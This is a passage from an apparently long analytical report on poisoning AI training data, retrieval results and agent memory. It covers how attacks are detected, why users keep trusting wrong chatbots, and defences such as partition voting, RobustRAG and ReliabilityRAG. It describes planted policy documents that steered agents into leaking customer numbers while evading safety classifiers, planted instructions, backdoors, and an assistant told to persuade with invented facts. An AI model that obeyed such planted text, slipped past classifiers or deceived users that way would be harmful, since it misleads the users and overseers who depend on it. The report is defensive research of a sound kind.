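Ordinary errors also make it harder to measure an attack's effect. In the test of misleading passages described earlier, one false passage raised GPT-4o's failure rate only from 38% to 42%. The study used 74 questions, but telling those two rates apart would take about 2,300 in each condition, or fewer if both conditions used the same questions.

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if poisoned pages are rare. Suppose one page in 10,000 is poisoned, and a detector flags 90% of the poisoned pages and 1% of the others. In a million pages, it flags 90 poisoned pages and about 10,000 clean ones, so fewer than one flagged page in 100 is poisoned. A developer could still delete every flagged page and lose only about 1% of the data. But the number of flagged pages would be almost the same without an attack, so it gives little indication of whether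 one took place.

### Lost sources and the misattribution gap

Investigators can often trace an error if the system recorded where its information came from. Without that record, they may blame the model and retrain it while the false document stays in memory and causes the same error again. *The Misattribution Gap* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated company in which three agents prepared reports from a shared document store. The researchers planted documents that looked like company policies, and these led the agents to include information that the rules prohibited, such as customer numbers.

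They then took 64 cases in which a planted document had caused harm and applied three existing methods for finding the cause of an agent's failure:

| Method | Diagnosis in the 64 cases |
|---|---|
| Looking for correlations in the log | memory in 32, the model in 32 |
| Working out from the log what would have prevented the failure | the model in 64 |
| Examining the agents' reasoning | no clear verdict in 64 |

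The paper's abstract states that the attribution system identified the model as the cause of failure in all 64 cases, but this is true of only one method. The methods are not very reliable on ordinary failures either, with a reported accuracy of 53.5%. The 64 documents were similar in design, so the misdiagnoses are closer to one repeated error than to 64 independent results.

Ahad and colleagues also tested four safety classifiers, programs that scan text for harmful content. Two of them, including one trained specifically on memory poisoning, flagged nothing. The other two flagged the agents' final output in 20% and 30% of checks, and one of these also flagged 14% of the planted documents when they arrived, although the abstract states that all four classifiers detected nothing. Because the researchers had designed the documents to pass such checks, these figures are weak evidence of how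 often classifiers would miss ordinary false text.

On the researchers' measure, safety fell to 19% of its starting level within five sessions and was still at that level after 20. Anyone who began monitoring after the fifth session would have recorded a stable system.

Ahad and colleagues also prove that any session log from an agent with poisoned memory could equally have come from a badly trained model with clean memory. Investigators therefore cannot be certain of the cause from the logs alone, but they can also examine the memory. When the researchers removed documents one at a time and reran the task, they identified the responsible document in 21 of 24 usable cases and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless ones. The agents' reasoning also cited the planted document as an authority in 59 of 65 cases, but the classifiers checked only the finished report.

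This was a steering attack, because every document pushed the agents towards a chosen violation. Contradictory notes might be even harder to diagnose, because an agent that gives a different deadline each time looks more like a faulty model than one that always gives the same false date.

### What gives an attack away

Gibberish is the easiest kind of poisoned data to notice. In the CISPA study, 98.3% of real web text passed a common set of quality rules, but only 36.3% of the output of the tarpit Iocaine did. Software still misses some nonsense that a person would spot at once. Nepenthes's meaningless text was more varied than real web pages by a standard measure of vocabulary.

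Sudden changes in how a model writes are also easy to notice. After Fore and colleagues trained Llama 2 on false climate claims, its average answer to a climate question shrank from 159 tokens to 20. When they asked whether human activities cause climate change, it replied that global warming was a hoax. The researchers expected most users to recognise such answers as faulty. They worried more about plausible errors stated calmly, such as the claim that sea levels had risen by only 4.2 millimetres since 1993, when the true figure is almost 10 centimetres.

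Automatic scores can drop when a model's style changes, even if its answers are still correct. When asked where the Eiffel Tower is, the original model gave a long answer and the poisoned one said only "Paris, France." One scoring program gave the long answer 0.85 out of 1 and the short one 0.01. A large drop may alert a developer that the model has changed, but it doesn't show which answers are false.

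Attackers who use more poisoned data run a greater risk of discovery. *Pick your Poison* (2023) tested image classifiers trained on different numbers of poisoned pictures and found that more poisoned pictures made the attack stronger but easier to detect. The attacks were backdoors, so the results may not apply exactly to false text. Large web campaigns, such as the Pravda network, also attract attention, but the conflicting audits of that network show that noticing a campaign is easier than measuring its effect.

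The false report of Donald Trump's death from rabies also became public soon. But known cases like this one are a biased sample, since they include only attacks that somebody noticed.

### What a defender can observe

Developers, the companies that run AI services and their users can each check different things:

| Observer | Can check | Usually cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training data, crawl records, accuracy by subject in each version | Documents that customers add later |
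| Company running a search tool or agent | Retrieved pages, stored notes, results with a document removed | The model's training data |
| User | Cited pages, answers to a repeated question | Uncited sources, stored notes, training data |

Checking crawl records can work when searching the content fails, as happened with Poison Fountain, but only for web addresses that somebody has already identified.

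Companies can also compare answers with a trusted source. For medical systems, the review *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends checking output against biomedical knowledge bases and testing for deliberate misinformation, because good benchmark scores alone don't show that a system is safe. These checks depend on the quality of the reference, which may have no entry for a new drug or a local rule.

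Testers who repeat a question to look for erratic behaviour should use the same temperature as the public service. Miller advises against lowering it just to get steadier scores. Some variation is normal, so testers need measurements from before the suspected attack. A company that starts keeping records only after users complain can't tell whether its system's answers vary more than they used to.

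## How bad answers turn into lost trust and lost value

Attackers who want to ruin an AI system's reputation assume that people will notice its bad answers and stop relying on it. Experiments support this assumption mainly when someone shows people the correct answers. In one experiment without that feedback, people accepted a chatbot's advice 89% of the time after four wrong answers in a row, about as often as after four right ones. An attack can still make a system less valuable, because some users will act on wrong answers and others will spend time checking right ones.

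Some defenders share the attackers' assumption. Ferentinos and colleagues write that AI's economic benefits disappear if people stop trusting it, and that a few news stories could destroy that trust beyond repair, for example stories about medical misinformation with tragic results. They offer no evidence that so few stories would be enough.

### Trust after repeated errors

The most direct test comes from Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant that had instructions to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right, right half the time or always wrong. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how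 often the participant switched to its answer:

| Experiment | Correct answers shown after each conversation? | Switched after four right answers | Switched after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 (420 people in eight groups) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | 48% |

In the first two experiments, the participant felt unsure about the fifth question. In the third, it was the question the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant had to talk people out of something they knew. The gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance.

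Participants' trust started high and fell only when feedback exposed the errors. Participants in the second experiment rated the always-wrong assistant as incorrect more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they relied on both equally. Jones and colleagues point out that quick feedback is rare in everyday life. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, and the results of financial or dietary advice may take months to appear.

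Even participants who knew the assistant was often wrong could not tell why, and rated honest error and deliberate deception almost equally likely (5.7 and 5.9 out of 7). Users of a poisoned chatbot may be no better at telling whether to blame the developer, an outside attacker or ordinary error.

These experiments probably overstate how persuasive a poisoned chatbot would be. The assistant, GPT-4.5, was told to persuade as effectively as it could and was allowed to invent facts, and the participants were psychology students. In the third experiment, a one-line answer without reasons persuaded 17% of people, while a conversation persuaded 42%.

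Older research found that people are quick to give up on machines that make mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 206 to 1,036 participants each. In the first, people predicted how well business students would do and could stake their bonus on their own forecasts or on a statistical model's. People who had seen the model's forecasts and the true results rated their confidence in the model at 2.49 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.04 among those who had seen neither. They were also less likely to choose the model, even if they had watched it outperform a human. This cost them money, since the model's forecasts would have earned participants an average of $1.78 and their own earned $1.38.

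The two sets of results are compatible. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the true outcome after every forecast, and the model's forecasts were numbers without explanations. Chatbot users usually see a fluent explanation but aren't shown the true outcome. In a fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

### How fast trust returns

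When people do see errors, a handful can affect their trust for the rest of an experiment. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, had people bet up to 10 cents on whether a simulated AI's answer was right. The AI stated its confidence each time, and participants then learned the truth. After ten normal questions, some groups saw a run of answers that were wrong but very confident, followed by normal questions up to a total of 60:

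| Confident errors | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Winnings after the errors ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 207¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 188¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 193¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 158¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 147¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 118¢ |

The AI was as reliable after the errors as before them, but people who had seen nine errors won 43% less than those who had seen none. They bet less and became worse at judging which answers were right. A single error had no clear effect on bets. The game took less than seven minutes on average, so it cannot show whether trust would have returned after a week.

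Good performance helps trust recover. *When AI Persuades* (2026) found that trust was lower after longer runs of detected misleading explanations (a correlation of −0.28) and higher after longer runs of correct ones (0.32). Both correlations are modest.

Apologies and explanations also help restore trust, at least with robots. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust fell from 76.5 to 57.0 when a robot failed to deliver materials, then rose to 65.6, recovering 44% of the loss, after it apologised with a sad face. *When Robots Say No* (2025), a study of 38 people, found that trust was still significantly lower at the end only if the robot had not explained its behaviour.

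Errors do not always reduce trust over time. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, trust declined over one series of medical cases and stayed fairly stable over another. The review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* warns that people may become so used to errors that they stop reacting to them, and calls for longer studies. Two studies in the review *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* found that patients think people can learn from past mistakes in a way that AI cannot, which may slow the recovery of trust in medical AI.

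### When the system contradicts itself

Visible contradictions make people more careful, but most still follow the AI. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with an AI's answers. People agreed with wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% of the time when it contradicted itself. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

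Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, showed 252 people one, two or three AI-written passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Among people whose first guess differed from the AI's answer, 54 of 57 switched to it when they saw either a single passage or several that agreed. When one of three passages disagreed with the other two, 38 of 54 (70%) switched to the majority answer. Contradictions lowered people's opinion of the AI's ability by 0.16 standard deviations, a small effect, and improved their understanding of the text by 0.13. Some participants said the differences had made them stop and think.

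Contradictory answers can even make a system seem knowledgeable. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people ten answers to the same question at once. They found no significant change in measured trust, though the sample was too small to rule out a change. Some participants took agreement between the answers as a sign of reliability, but one thought that differing answers showed how much the model knew.

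All three studies showed people the contradictions. But a user who asks for the flood-relief deadline once and gets 12 May won't notice a contradiction, even if the next user gets 3 August. An attack that produces ten different dates may therefore damage trust less than the attacker expects, unless users compare answers or a journalist does it for them.

### Warnings

Apparently no published experiment has warned people that someone may have poisoned a chatbot and then measured how much they relied on it. General warnings about errors have had weak effects. In their first experiments, Jones and colleagues told participants that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically, but when participants got no feedback, about nine in ten still switched to its answer.

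*The Transparency Trap* (2026) found that people still rated AI content as generally credible when it carried a disclaimer that it might be inaccurate or incomplete. Some took the disclaimer as a sign of honesty, and others seemed to ignore it as routine text.

A stronger warning can make people worse at using an AI's advice. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, had 61 people in a laboratory and 70 online classify images with advice from a simulated AI that became less accurate partway through. Telling participants to stay sceptical and review every piece of advice made their performance worse. Participants also reported more trust and less distrust after the bad advice, although the researchers had expected trust to fall. An attacker's public claim to have poisoned a chatbot might therefore leave most users relying on it as before, while making some of them worse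 at using its correct answers.

### Surveys and use

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) reports how hallucinations, false statements that a model makes up, had affected users' trust. About half (49%) said their trust had not changed, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. Many said their trust in an answer depended on how important the question was.

Known failures have not visibly stopped people from using AI. The Strategist's *Protecting truth in the era of AI mediation* cites a 2025 study by European broadcasters that found significant problems in 45% of AI answers to 3,000 news questions. It also cites a survey of about 12,000 people in six countries that found only 6% used generative AI for news each week, though the share was rising. In a Pew survey of 5,023 American adults, 50% were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in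 daily life, and 10% more excited than concerned. ChatGPT nevertheless had more than 700 million weekly users in 2025, according to a count cited by Jones and colleagues.

Errors may still affect use despite these figures. Growth might have been faster without the errors, and a person may keep using a chatbot for recipes after giving it up for medical questions. There appear to be no published figures on whether DuckDuckGo lost users after the false report of Trump's death.

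### A simple model of value

An attack can reduce a system's value without making it useless. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a correct answer is worth 10 points to a user and that acting on a wrong one costs 50. If the system is right with probability p, the average value of an answer is

V = 10p − 50(1 − p) = 60p − 50

Now suppose that checking an answer costs 3 points and catches every error. A wrong answer then does no harm but brings no benefit, so the average value is

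V = 10p − 3

| Accuracy | Value without checking | Value with checking |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 8.8 | 6.8 |
| 94% | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| 90% | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 83.3% | 0 | 5.3 |
| 80% | −2.0 | 5.0 |

Users do best to trust the system when it is 98% accurate, but to check every answer when accuracy falls below 94%. If an attack lowers accuracy from 98% to 90%, the system's value to users who start checking falls from 8.8 to 6.0, a loss of about a third, even though they never act on a false answer.

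Checking is less effective in practice. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. People spent 2.11 minutes on a question when they opened a source and 1.08 minutes when they didn't. When the AI was wrong, those who opened a source found the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, though the questions were deliberately hard. In the model, when the AI is 90% accurate, checking is worthwhile only if it catches more than 60% of errors. If it caught 37%, the value would be about 2.9, compared with 4.0 without checking.

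The harm also depends on the stakes. If a wrong answer lost the user only 5 points, as a poor film recommendation might, the same fall in accuracy would reduce the value of an unchecked answer from 9.7 to 8.5, and nobody would need to check. An attack on general reliability therefore most harms people who use the system for serious decisions.

### Actual and perceived reliability

Users decide whether to check according to how reliable they think a system is, which may differ from how reliable it really is. With the original numbers, the model gives:

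| Actual accuracy | Accuracy the user assumes | Does the user check? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 98% | No | 8.8 |
| 98% | 90% | Yes | 6.8 |
| 90% | 98% | No | 4.0 |
| 90% | 90% | Yes | 6.0 |

In this model, a false rumour that an undamaged AI system has been poisoned lowers the value users get from each answer by 2 points, because they check answers unnecessarily. Real damage lowers it by 2.8 points if users know about it and by 4.8, the largest loss of the three, if they don't.

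Publicity about AI errors can reduce trust even when the answers have not changed. Some participants in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* had never heard of hallucinations and lost trust when the survey showed them an example. One wrote that every answer AI had ever given now felt insecure.

Politics can have the same effect. The Strategist describes arguments on the social network X in which the chatbot Grok gives a mainstream answer with citations, and users who dislike the answer accuse the chatbot of bias, censorship or foreign influence. A system can therefore lose users' trust by answering correctly, and it may keep that trust after giving a wrong answer that is well written.

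### Distrust as the real aim

An opinion article in The Strategist argues that hostile information operations aim less to persuade people than to erode people's standards for deciding what to trust. By that reasoning, distrust of chatbots would itself be a success. The article does not document a campaign against AI with that aim. The aim would fit Poison Fountain better than the Pravda network, which needs chatbots to remain credible.

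The experiments suggest that it is difficult to make people distrust a chatbot. People start with high trust in their chatbot, rarely see its errors exposed, and often follow it even after they do. An attacker can more easily cause bad decisions or waste people's time than get them to give up the system. People may also distrust mainly the answers they already dislike. If so, a campaign could make public arguments worse without much reducing everyday use.

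### Who else pays

These attacks harm users directly, including those who agree with the attackers about AI. People who never use a chatbot can also suffer if an official, doctor or journalist acts on a false answer.

The people who run honest websites, many of them volunteers, have to remove planted text. The blog post *All you need to poison an LLM is 13 words*, a comment on the Cornell Tech study of planted Reddit text, predicts that marketers will fill public forums with disguised promotion. Moderators may not be able to keep up, and members may move to private groups that crawlers cannot read. The public web would then lose some of the honest pages that now compete with false ones, which would make later attacks easier.

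Smaller developers are likely to pay more per user than large ones for data curation, outside fact-checking and human review. Ferentinos and colleagues describe these measures as expensive, and much of the cost does not depend on the number of users. A $1 million review costs one cent per user for a company with 100 million users and $10 per user for one with 100,000. Ferentinos and colleagues also note that a model would have a competitive advantage if it stayed trustworthy while others were poisoned.

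Speakers of smaller languages are more exposed because their languages have fewer true pages to offset the false ones, which may explain the frequent Pravda citations in Gaelic, Finnish and the Scandinavian languages. They may also have fewer independent sources for checking an answer, in which case the model's 3-point penalty for checking would be too low for them.

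## Defences and what they cost

Developers can act against false data before training, during training, when a system answers a question, and after someone finds damage. Every defence reduces accuracy, speed or coverage. The best-measured defences are those used when a system answers a question. In one experiment, a single false document among ten cut an ordinary system's accuracy from 77% to 45%. A system that first compared the answers from each document scored 76% without the attack and 70% with it. Such comparisons work only if true documents outnumber false ones that agree with each other, so they help least in data voids, where reliable documents are scarce.

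### Filtering by origin

Filters that check only style miss fluent falsehoods, so a better filter would also need to take into account who could have written the text. Graf and colleagues suggest that extraction software remove visitors' comments or assess them separately from the rest of the page. This would lose little on a news site, but a forum page consists of visitors' posts, which may contain the only written answer to an obscure question.

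Developers could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Comments appear on about 3.4% of crawled pages, and about 23% of pages with comment systems have such an open form, so the rule would affect roughly

0.034 × 0.23 ≈ 0.008, or 0.8%

of all pages. That is a small loss, but attackers can register accounts, and the rule does nothing about false pages on the attackers' own sites.

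A third proposal is to compare copies of a page from successive crawls and flag the page if new visitor text has appeared. This could expose a sudden burst of planted comments, but it would also flag honest discussions that had grown between crawls, and it cannot be used on new pages, which have no earlier copy. If developers extended the check to whole pages, it would flag a ministry's real change of deadline from 30 June to 31 July just as it would flag a false date inserted by an attacker.

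Graf and colleagues did not test these proposals, so nobody knows how much poison or true text they would remove. Website owners could reduce the problem at its source by requiring accounts, limiting how fast visitors can post, or moderating comments. WordPress runs 85.2% of the pages with comments, so a change to its default settings could reach many sites at once. These measures would mean more work for moderators and fewer comments from honest visitors who do not want an account.

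Rewriting web text with a language model removes most gibberish but, as described earlier, leaves about two-thirds of false claims in place. The model must also process every document.

### Trusted and licensed sources

Developers can avoid much of the poisoned data on the open web by relying on sources they already trust. Ferentinos and colleagues recommend giving more weight to authoritative sources on sensitive subjects and less to medical pages that mostly cite little-known journals. They also suggest checking text about sub-Saharan Africa against local fact-checkers such as Africa Check, and paying for that work. They give no measurements of how well any of this works.

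Apart from expense, the main drawback of these defences is the loss of true but obscure text. Suppose 100 pages correctly give a national flood-relief deadline, 60 of them on well-known sites. Five pages correctly give a district's deadline, all on local blogs. An attacker then publishes 50 false pages about each deadline on new websites. A filter that keeps only well-known sites removes all 100 false pages. It leaves 60 true pages about the national deadline but none about the district's, so a model trained on the filtered pages would not learn the district's deadline.

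Licensing can restore some of the missing text, but it is less practical for thousands of small sites because a developer would have to find and pay each owner separately.

### Voting between separately trained models

A developer who cannot find the poisoned documents can limit how many models each one affects. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate slices and trains one model on each. A fixed rule assigns every item to a slice based only on its content, so adding an item changes only one slice and the model trained on it. All the models then vote on the answer.

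Suppose 100 models vote on the flood-relief deadline. Seventy choose 30 June, 20 choose 31 July and ten choose other dates. In the worst case, one poisoned document switches one model from 30 June to 31 July, which narrows the gap by two votes. After 24 such documents, the vote is 46 to 44 and the answer has not changed. After 25 it is 45 to 45. If ties go to the false date, the number of documents that the vote can withstand is

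⌊(70 − 20 − 1) / 2⌋ = 24

where the brackets mean rounding down. If ties go to the leading answer, the number is 25. The guarantee holds whatever the documents contain. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that it also covers backdoors, provided that the attacker has to plant them through the training data.

An attacker needs more documents to change the winning answer with scattered falsehoods than with a single one. Suppose the 30 models that did not choose 30 June give three votes to each of ten false dates. An attacker who pushes one of those dates needs 34 documents to overtake 30 June, which makes the vote 37 to 36. An attacker who spreads the documents evenly over all ten needs at least 61. But if the system refuses to answer unless more than half the models agree, 20 documents with any mixture of false dates are enough to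 make it refuse.

### Why a flood exceeds the guarantee

A campaign of thousands of pages is far beyond a guarantee of 24. If the rule distributes 1,000 poisoned documents evenly at random over 100 slices, the chance that a particular slice receives none is

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

Every model has then almost certainly learned from some poisoned data. The models may still answer correctly, because one false page rarely changes what a model has learned, but there is no longer a mathematical guarantee that they will.

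Using more slices raises the limit but leaves each model with less text to learn from. To withstand 5,000 poisoned documents with the same vote shares, the developer would need about 20,000 models. If the training data contained 11 trillion tokens, each model would learn from 550 million, compared with 110 billion with 100 slices. Models trained on so little text would probably learn too little to produce the same 50-point lead.

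Even with 100 slices, obscure facts get little protection. If only 20 pages mention a district's deadline, at most 20 of the 100 models are trained on those pages. Even if all 20 vote correctly and the other 80 abstain, the guarantee covers at most ten poisoned documents.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a learner needs at least n clean examples to predict something correctly, a training set of N examples can tolerate a number of poisoned ones roughly proportional to N/n. If this is true, no defence can beat partition voting with the most data-efficient learner by more than a constant factor.

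Levine and Feizi tested their method on image classifiers. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the guarantee covered more than 500 added pictures for at least half the test images. On CIFAR-10, which contains harder-to-classify photographs of animals and vehicles, it covered only nine. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) found that when the individual classifiers were robust, a few slices could give stronger guarantees against false labels than many slices.

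### Voting on text

Voting is harder for models that write text, because a change to one word affects every word that follows. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) distinguish stability, meaning that poison cannot change the text at all, from validity, meaning that it cannot produce a particular harmful text. Their method gave validity guarantees for an agent's use of tools when an attacker could alter up to 0.5% of the training examples. In practical tests with backdoors, voting cut the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%.

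A validity guarantee is of limited use against a scorched earth attack, which succeeds if the system gives any wrong answer. Stability is the relevant protection, and in one of the paper's main tests it covered eight tokens, roughly the length of a short sentence with a date.

Training takes little more computation than usual because each model sees only a slice of the data. Answering with 100 models takes about 100 times the computation of answering with one model of the same size, because every model helps choose each token. Training only part of each model makes answering faster but weakens the guarantees. The experiments covered post-training, and nobody appears to have applied the method to the pretraining of a large commercial model.

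### Answering from each passage separately

Retrieval systems can use voting without training extra models. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which has a model answer the question several times, each time from a single retrieved passage. In one version, software then counts how many answers contain each keyword, discards the rare keywords and has the model write a final answer from the rest. A false passage can therefore affect its own answer and the final count, but not the answers drawn from other passages.

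For short answers, the default rule keeps a keyword if it appears in at least two of ten answers. Suppose each date counts as one keyword. If five passages give the true date, 30 June, and the other five each give a different false date, only 30 June survives. If the five false passages all give 31 July, both dates survive and the defence no longer helps. The defence therefore works better against false passages that disagree with each other than against ones that agree, as expected from the dilution argument.

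Without an attack, Mistral 7B scored 69% on 100 questions about recent news with ordinary retrieval and 71% with RobustRAG. With one false passage among ten, ordinary retrieval fell to 16%, while RobustRAG scored 72%. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that no single planted passage, whatever it contained, would make the answer wrong. With five false passages among ten, they could not prove this kind of protection for any of the questions.

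RobustRAG took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as ordinary retrieval. It also lost quality in longer texts, because a list of keywords leaves out much of the passages' content. On biographies, the quality score fell from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100 when there was no attack.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps whole documents instead of keywords. It also answers from each document separately, then uses a second model to find pairs of answers that contradict each other. It selects the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict each other and writes the final answer from them. If two groups are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked search results.

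The table shows accuracy on the same kind of news questions when one of ten documents was false:

| Model and method | No attack | False document ranked first | False document ranked tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, ordinary retrieval | 77% | 45% | 55% |
| GPT-4o mini, RobustRAG | 71% | 67% | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini, ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 76% |
| Mistral 7B, ordinary retrieval | 64% | 43% | 17% |
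| Mistral 7B, RobustRAG | 56% | 53% | 55% |
| Mistral 7B, ReliabilityRAG | 70% | 70% | 70% |

With Mistral 7B, ReliabilityRAG raised the typical time per question from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds. A version for 50 documents raised it from 0.25 to 1.32 seconds. These delays are small for a system that already takes several seconds, but a company that answers millions of questions also has to pay for the extra computing.

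A passage written to stop the system from answering has little effect on these methods, because both discard individual answers of "I don't know". A vaguer passage can be harder to filter out. Shen and colleagues planted instructions that made the model answer with both the true and the false option, and their contradiction detector rarely flagged these answers. When the planted document ranked first, it entered the selected group for 72.4% of questions, compared with 61.4% for an ordinary attack. Accuracy did not fall, because the model usually chose the true option once it saw the other documents. Shen and colleagues did not test an attack that used many documents with different false answers.

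### How many bad passages a system can tolerate

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that avoids writing an answer from every passage. The software converts small combinations of passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, looks for the tightest cluster containing more than half the combinations, and uses the combination at its centre. With 20% of the retrieved passages poisoned, the system answered 71% of questions correctly on one collection and gave the attacker's answer to 1%.

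The guarantee holds only if more than half the combinations contain no false passages. Ten passages taken in pairs give 45 combinations. With two false passages, 28 of the pairs (62%) are clean, and a third reduces that to 21 (47%). The method therefore guarantees protection against two false passages out of ten, but not three. Even then, the proof only limits how far the combined meaning can shift, which does not ensure a correct answer.

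All these methods need enough passages that contain the answer. Ordinary search results may not supply them, and adding more results helps only if the extra ones are relevant. In the web results that Shen and colleagues used, the correct answer appeared word for word in an average of only 26% of documents for the news questions, and in 19% and 31% for two other collections. At 26%, about three of every ten results would be useful, so three or four false documents that agreed with each other could produce a false answer despite being a minority.

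### Counting publishers instead of pages

One attacker can publish many pages cheaply, so a system can make flooding harder by counting each publisher once. Suppose a search returns ten pages about the flood-relief deadline. Four give 30 June, one each from the ministry, a council and two newspapers. The other six give 31 July but all come from one publisher, so 30 June leads by four publishers to one.

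| Unit counted | Votes for 30 June | Votes for 31 July | Winning date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 4 | 6 | 31 July |
| Publishers | 4 | 1 | 30 June |

An attacker needs five false pages to beat four true ones if the system counts pages, and all five can be on one website. Counting publishers instead would force the attacker to use five that appear independent. RobustRAG could easily make this change, because it can already put several passages in one group. Xiang and colleagues group neighbouring search results, but grouping by publisher would confine the six false pages to one answer.

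It is hard to decide who counts as a separate publisher. The Pravda network has about 150 sites, and a rule that counts domain names could give the network as many as 150 votes. Ownership records or identical text might reveal the connection, but a careful attacker can hide both. Counting domain names would also give 20 newspapers that reprint the same agency report 20 votes for what is really one source. Yet it would treat a large forum as one publisher, reducing thousands of unconnected people to one vote.

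A system can also give some sources more weight than others. For sets of 50 documents, Shen and colleagues draw samples in which each document is 10% less likely to appear than the one ranked above it, so the first is about 175 times as likely to appear as the last. In a test with planted instructions, the attacker's answer appeared about 22% of the time when the planted document ranked first, but only about 1% when it ranked last. Weighting by rank makes sense if reaching the top of the results is difficult. However, an attacker who does reach the top gains from the extra weight, and a local site with the only correct answer may count for almost nothing if it ranks low.

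### Checking facts and sources

An agent can look for outside evidence before it accepts a document. Schlichtkrull tested this by giving models a sentence that refuted a false document, a warning about its source, or both. The table shows the share of false documents that three of the 19 models still passed on to the user:

| Model | No protection | Fact-check | Source warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
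| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Command R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |

Source warnings worked better than fact-checks for every model, perhaps because a model can dismiss one correction more easily than a poor reputation.

Schlichtkrull wrote the fact-checks and warnings for the test, so the models did not have to find them. Automatic fact-checkers correctly verify only about 60–65% of real claims. If GPT-4.1 received both kinds of help for 60% of false documents and none for the rest, it would pass on about

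0.60 × 6.7% + 0.40 × 90% ≈ 40%

This assumes that the fact-checker is never wrong. The test also included no true documents, so it does not show how often warnings would make a model reject accurate information from an unfamiliar site.

Fact-checking takes extra searches and time, and Schlichtkrull suggests saving it for claims that are doubtful or could cause serious harm. Misleading claims often recur, so a database of earlier fact-checks can reduce the work, but it cannot help with a claim that nobody has checked yet. After a disaster, for example, people want to donate immediately, before reliable reports about a charity exist. An attacker may also poison the sources that the fact-checker searches.

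### Refusing, answering or reporting the conflict

A system that refuses whenever its sources conflict gives a scorched earth attacker exactly the result the attacker wanted. One that always answers can be wrong, and the user may not know that the sources disagreed. Suppose a search returns ten pages that all give 30 June, and an attacker replaces some of them with pages that all give 31 July. The number of replacements the attacker needs depends on the system's rule:

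| Rule | False pages needed to stop an answer | False pages needed to produce a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse if any page disagrees | 1 | 10 |
| Answer only if more than half agree | 5 | 6 |
| Always give the most common date | Never refuses | 6 |

The strictest rule best protects a system from being steered to an attacker's answer, but also makes it easiest for an attacker to stop the system from answering. Tests that measure only the attack success rate miss this problem, because a system that never answers gets a perfect score. Tan and colleagues therefore define a good defence as one that minimises successful attacks while keeping accuracy above a set minimum.

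Reporting the conflict is often better than either refusing or guessing. The model of value from the previous section gives a rough comparison. A correct answer is worth 10 points, acting on a wrong one costs 50, and following up the sources costs 3. Suppose a user who sees the conflict finds the right answer 60% of the time and otherwise does nothing. The average value of a report is then 0.6 × 10 − 3 = 3 points:

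| Chance that the most common answer is right | Give that answer | Refuse | Report the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| 85% | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 70% | −8 | 0 | 3 |

With these invented numbers, the system should give a plain answer only if it is at least about 88% likely to be right. If a wrong answer lost 5 points instead of 50, a plain answer would be best in all three rows. If users found the right answer only 37% of the time, as in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, a report would be worth 0.7 points, barely more than a refusal.

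How a chatbot presents conflicting dates also matters. If it lists ten dates as if they were equally credible, it tells the user only that nobody knows the deadline, which suits the attacker. A more useful answer would state that the ministry gives 30 June, that other dates appear only on unfamiliar sites, and that the user can confirm the deadline on the ministry's page. The chatbot can give such an answer only if it has some evidence about the sources. If ten unknown sites give ten dates and nothing favours any of them, it should say that it cannot tell which is right.

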